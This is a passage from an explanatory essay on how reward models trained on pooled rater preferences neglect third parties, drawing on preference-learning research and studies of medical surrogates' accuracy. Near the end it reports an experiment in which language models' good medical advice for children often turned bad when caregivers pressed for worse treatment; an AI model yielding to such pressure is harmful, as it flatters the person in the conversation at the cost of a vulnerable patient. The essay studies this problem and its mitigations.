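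Independents predicted Republicans' reactions better than Democrats did. The independents' most common guesses agreed with Republicans' own most common answers at 0.354, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When everyone gave their own opinion, Republicans and all other raters agreed at 0.394. The second figure also includes Democrats, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that asking people to imagine a Republican's reaction added little.

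Pandita and colleagues propose a sensible rule. If one group predicts another well, a developer can recruit fewer people from the second group. If no group does, the developer has to recruit from all of them. To apply the rule, though, the developer must first ask some members of the second group.

### What is lost when raters are anonymous

Even when affected people are among the raters, their views can be lost if the developer pools all the choices without recording who made them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a rater's choice but is not visible to the reward model.

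In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, who are mostly well-off students. The well-off students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the students are well-off and each lose 1 unit of value if the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% each gain 20 units. Mentioning it is then worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 units per student on average. But students prefer the response without it in 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores mentioning it ln 4 ≈ 1.39 lower than leaving it out.

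Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with enough data, standard preference learning ranks answers by *Borda count*, the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to one of the alternatives. Borda count measures how often people prefer an answer and gives little weight to how much the choice matters to them.

Pooling raters' choices can also produce answers that nobody wants. In a toy example by Dumoulin and colleagues, one rater likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee, and the dataset doesn't record who made each choice. A model trained as if one person made every choice learns to serve lukewarm coffee. The researchers got a similar result when they trained a language model on the choices of two simulated raters, one who liked short sentences and one who liked long ones. It wrote far more medium-length sentences than a model trained on either rater's choices alone.

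*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of people and three summary lengths. The last row follows from the Bradley-Terry formula.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Value to type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
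| Average chance of beating another length | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average value but ranks first. The result can also depend on which answers the developer offers. Shirali and colleagues found that for 306 of 1,519 survey questions, the ranking would change if some options were compared more often than others.

A developer cannot always detect such disagreements in anonymous data. Suppose half of all raters choose A over B. Everyone may find the two equally good and pick at random, or half may strongly want A and half strongly want B. If each rater answers only once, the data look the same in both cases.

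Shirali and colleagues proved more generally that, without information about the raters, no *M-estimator* can consistently estimate how widely people's preferences between two answers vary. M-estimators choose the model with the lowest average error on the data, and they include most methods in practical use. "Consistently" means that the estimate approaches the truth as the data grows, so collecting more anonymous ratings doesn't solve the problem.

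The proof no longer applies if the developer has a little more information. Suppose each rater in the example answers twice. The two answers will match half the time if raters pick at random, and almost always if they have firm views. The developer has to know that the same person gave both answers, but not who that person is.

Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier proposed a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which raters had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and it detected the inconsistency caused by mixing the two criteria. Developers can therefore use it to detect hidden context even when the raters are anonymous. But the model assumes that people's scores vary in a particular way, and the later proof implies that its estimates of disagreement can't be reliable in general.

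These methods would help the brother only if he or people like him were among the raters. Linking each rater's answers shows how the raters differ from one another, but it provides no information about people who weren't asked.

### How well relatives speak for patients

Medicine has decades of evidence on how well one person can answer for another. Relatives often have to make decisions for patients who can't. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes two standards they can follow: *substituted judgement*, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen, and *best interests*, which means choosing what would be best for the patient's overall well-being.

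The best-known figure on substituted judgement comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by Shalowitz and colleagues of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and surrogates predicted their answers correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates were no more accurate if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment preferences with them beforehand.

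Relatives also tend to overestimate how well they know each other's wishes. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) studied 667 people in Switzerland aged 50 or over. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes for the end of life rather well or very well. Depending on the question, between 35% and 81% gave the right answer. Many of the errors were in how strongly the partner felt, such as answering "important" instead of "very important". On average, people matched their partner's exact answer on 5.1 of 11 questions about care, but got the general direction right on 8.6.

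Surrogates may make these errors partly because they imagine themselves in the patient's place. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* found that surrogates were more likely to project their own life stories than to simulate those of their relatives, even when told to take the relative's view.

High average accuracy can also hide the people whose choices surrogates predict worst. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, surrogates correctly predicted 96% of 200 patients' decisions about a clot-dissolving drug, because nearly everyone wanted it. Five patients would have refused, and the surrogates identified only one of them. In a second scenario, 19 patients would have wanted a procedure to remove the clot, and the surrogates identified two of them.

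Software can predict patients' wishes as accurately as relatives do, using very little information. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) tested a simple rule based on surveys of the American public. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases, which were easier than those in the full review. But the rule gives everyone in the same situation the same answer, so it is wrong about every patient with an unusual wish.

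### What carries over to AI raters

The percentages don't apply to chatbots, because choosing a chatbot's reply is very different from deciding about resuscitation. But if husbands and wives often misjudge each other's wishes, a developer shouldn't assume that strangers can judge what the brother would want, however confident they are. Developers should also measure accuracy separately for people with minority views, because a rater pool can score well overall while misjudging nearly all of those people.

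Rating instructions should also specify which standard to use. "Which reply is better?" could mean better for the woman, closer to what her brother wants, or better for him. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a prediction of what the person would have decided and the moral claim that others should act on it. A rater could correctly predict that the brother wants his sister to lend him money he will gamble away, and still reasonably prefer a reply that advises against the loan.

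Doctors turn to relatives because the patient can't answer, but the brother can. A chatbot could suggest that his sister ask him before she decides, which would help more than any rater's guess. The medical comparison is closer for young children and animals, because nobody can find out their considered wishes. Raters can mostly judge only what would be in the child's or animal's interests.

### Ways to give affected people weight

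The most direct way is to recruit affected people as raters. A developer could ask people who have had gambling debts, and their relatives, to compare replies about gambling. They know things that other raters don't. Weerasooriya and colleagues showed that a study can set minimum numbers for each group. But recruits speak for people in similar situations, not for this particular brother. Some groups are also hard to reach, and Fleisig and colleagues point out that members of a persecuted minority may be in danger if they identify themselves. Raters may also have a reason to misreport their preferences. Under Borda count, someone can help a favourite answer by ranking its strongest rival last, even if they like that rival.

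Predicting affected people's views is cheaper than recruiting them as raters, and it works for groups too small to supply raters for every question. The main objection is that the predictions are only as good as the records they are based on. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that medical records often contain too little about the preferences of marginalised patients.

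Some researchers would therefore train a model on one patient's own messages and posts. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if these reveal what the patient wanted, doctors can read them directly, and if they don't, the model will produce plausible guesses based on other people. Her objection is weaker for chatbots, because nobody could read the records of everyone mentioned in a conversation. But a chatbot would invade the brother's privacy if it searched his messages to find out what he wants.

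*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Of these, 21 supported using software that predicts patients' preferences, but a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use it.

A developer can also state how it combines people's preferences, instead of leaving this to the training method's default. Suppose nine onlookers each gain 1 unit from the reply that tells the woman to cut her brother off, and her brother loses 20 units. A majority vote favours the reply by nine to one, but its average value is (9 − 20) / 10 = −1.1, so a rule based on averages rejects it.

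Shirali and colleagues favour the average and show that comparisons support only weighted sums of people's scores. Comparisons show how much better one answer is for a person than another, but not how well off that person is to begin with, so a rule such as "help whoever is worst off" gives no clear result. They accept that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight. The objection is that choosing the weights is political, and that averages can give people with extreme preferences too much power. Rules for deciding together about a group photo have the same problem.

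The last option is to write duties to third parties into a model's principles. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave. Such a document can require a model to consider people outside the conversation, including those whom no rater represents.

In the medical experiment's closest test, Mishra and colleagues instructed the adviser to put appropriate care for the patient first while acknowledging the caregiver's wishes. They used the cases about children, with caregivers who pressed for worse treatment. With the instruction, the share of good advice that turned bad fell from 56.7% to 42.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40.1% to 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 80.8% to 77.2% for Qwen 3 8B, a much smaller model. Training a model on a written principle might work better than adding an instruction to its prompt, but the experiment didn't test that.

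A written duty also leaves the model to infer the brother's needs from his sister's account of him, and the company that writes the duty can change it. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* makes a similar point about users, who depend on features that the developer chose and may revise. The brother is in a weaker position than those users because he isn't a customer who could leave.

All four approaches require deciding who counts as affected. In Fleisig and colleagues' system, a language model does this, often imperfectly. In most US states, if a patient hasn't chosen a surrogate, a standard list determines which relative decides. Nobody has drawn up such a list for chatbot conversations. The brother would clearly belong on it, but his children and the people he owes money to also have something at stake.

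A list that is too short leaves out people whom the advice will hurt, but if the list is very long and everyone on it has equal weight, the brother's interests count for little. A randomly chosen panel, like the consent assemblies Kyi and colleagues propose for decisions about data, could draw up the list instead of the developer. But whoever convened the panel would first have to decide whom to invite.
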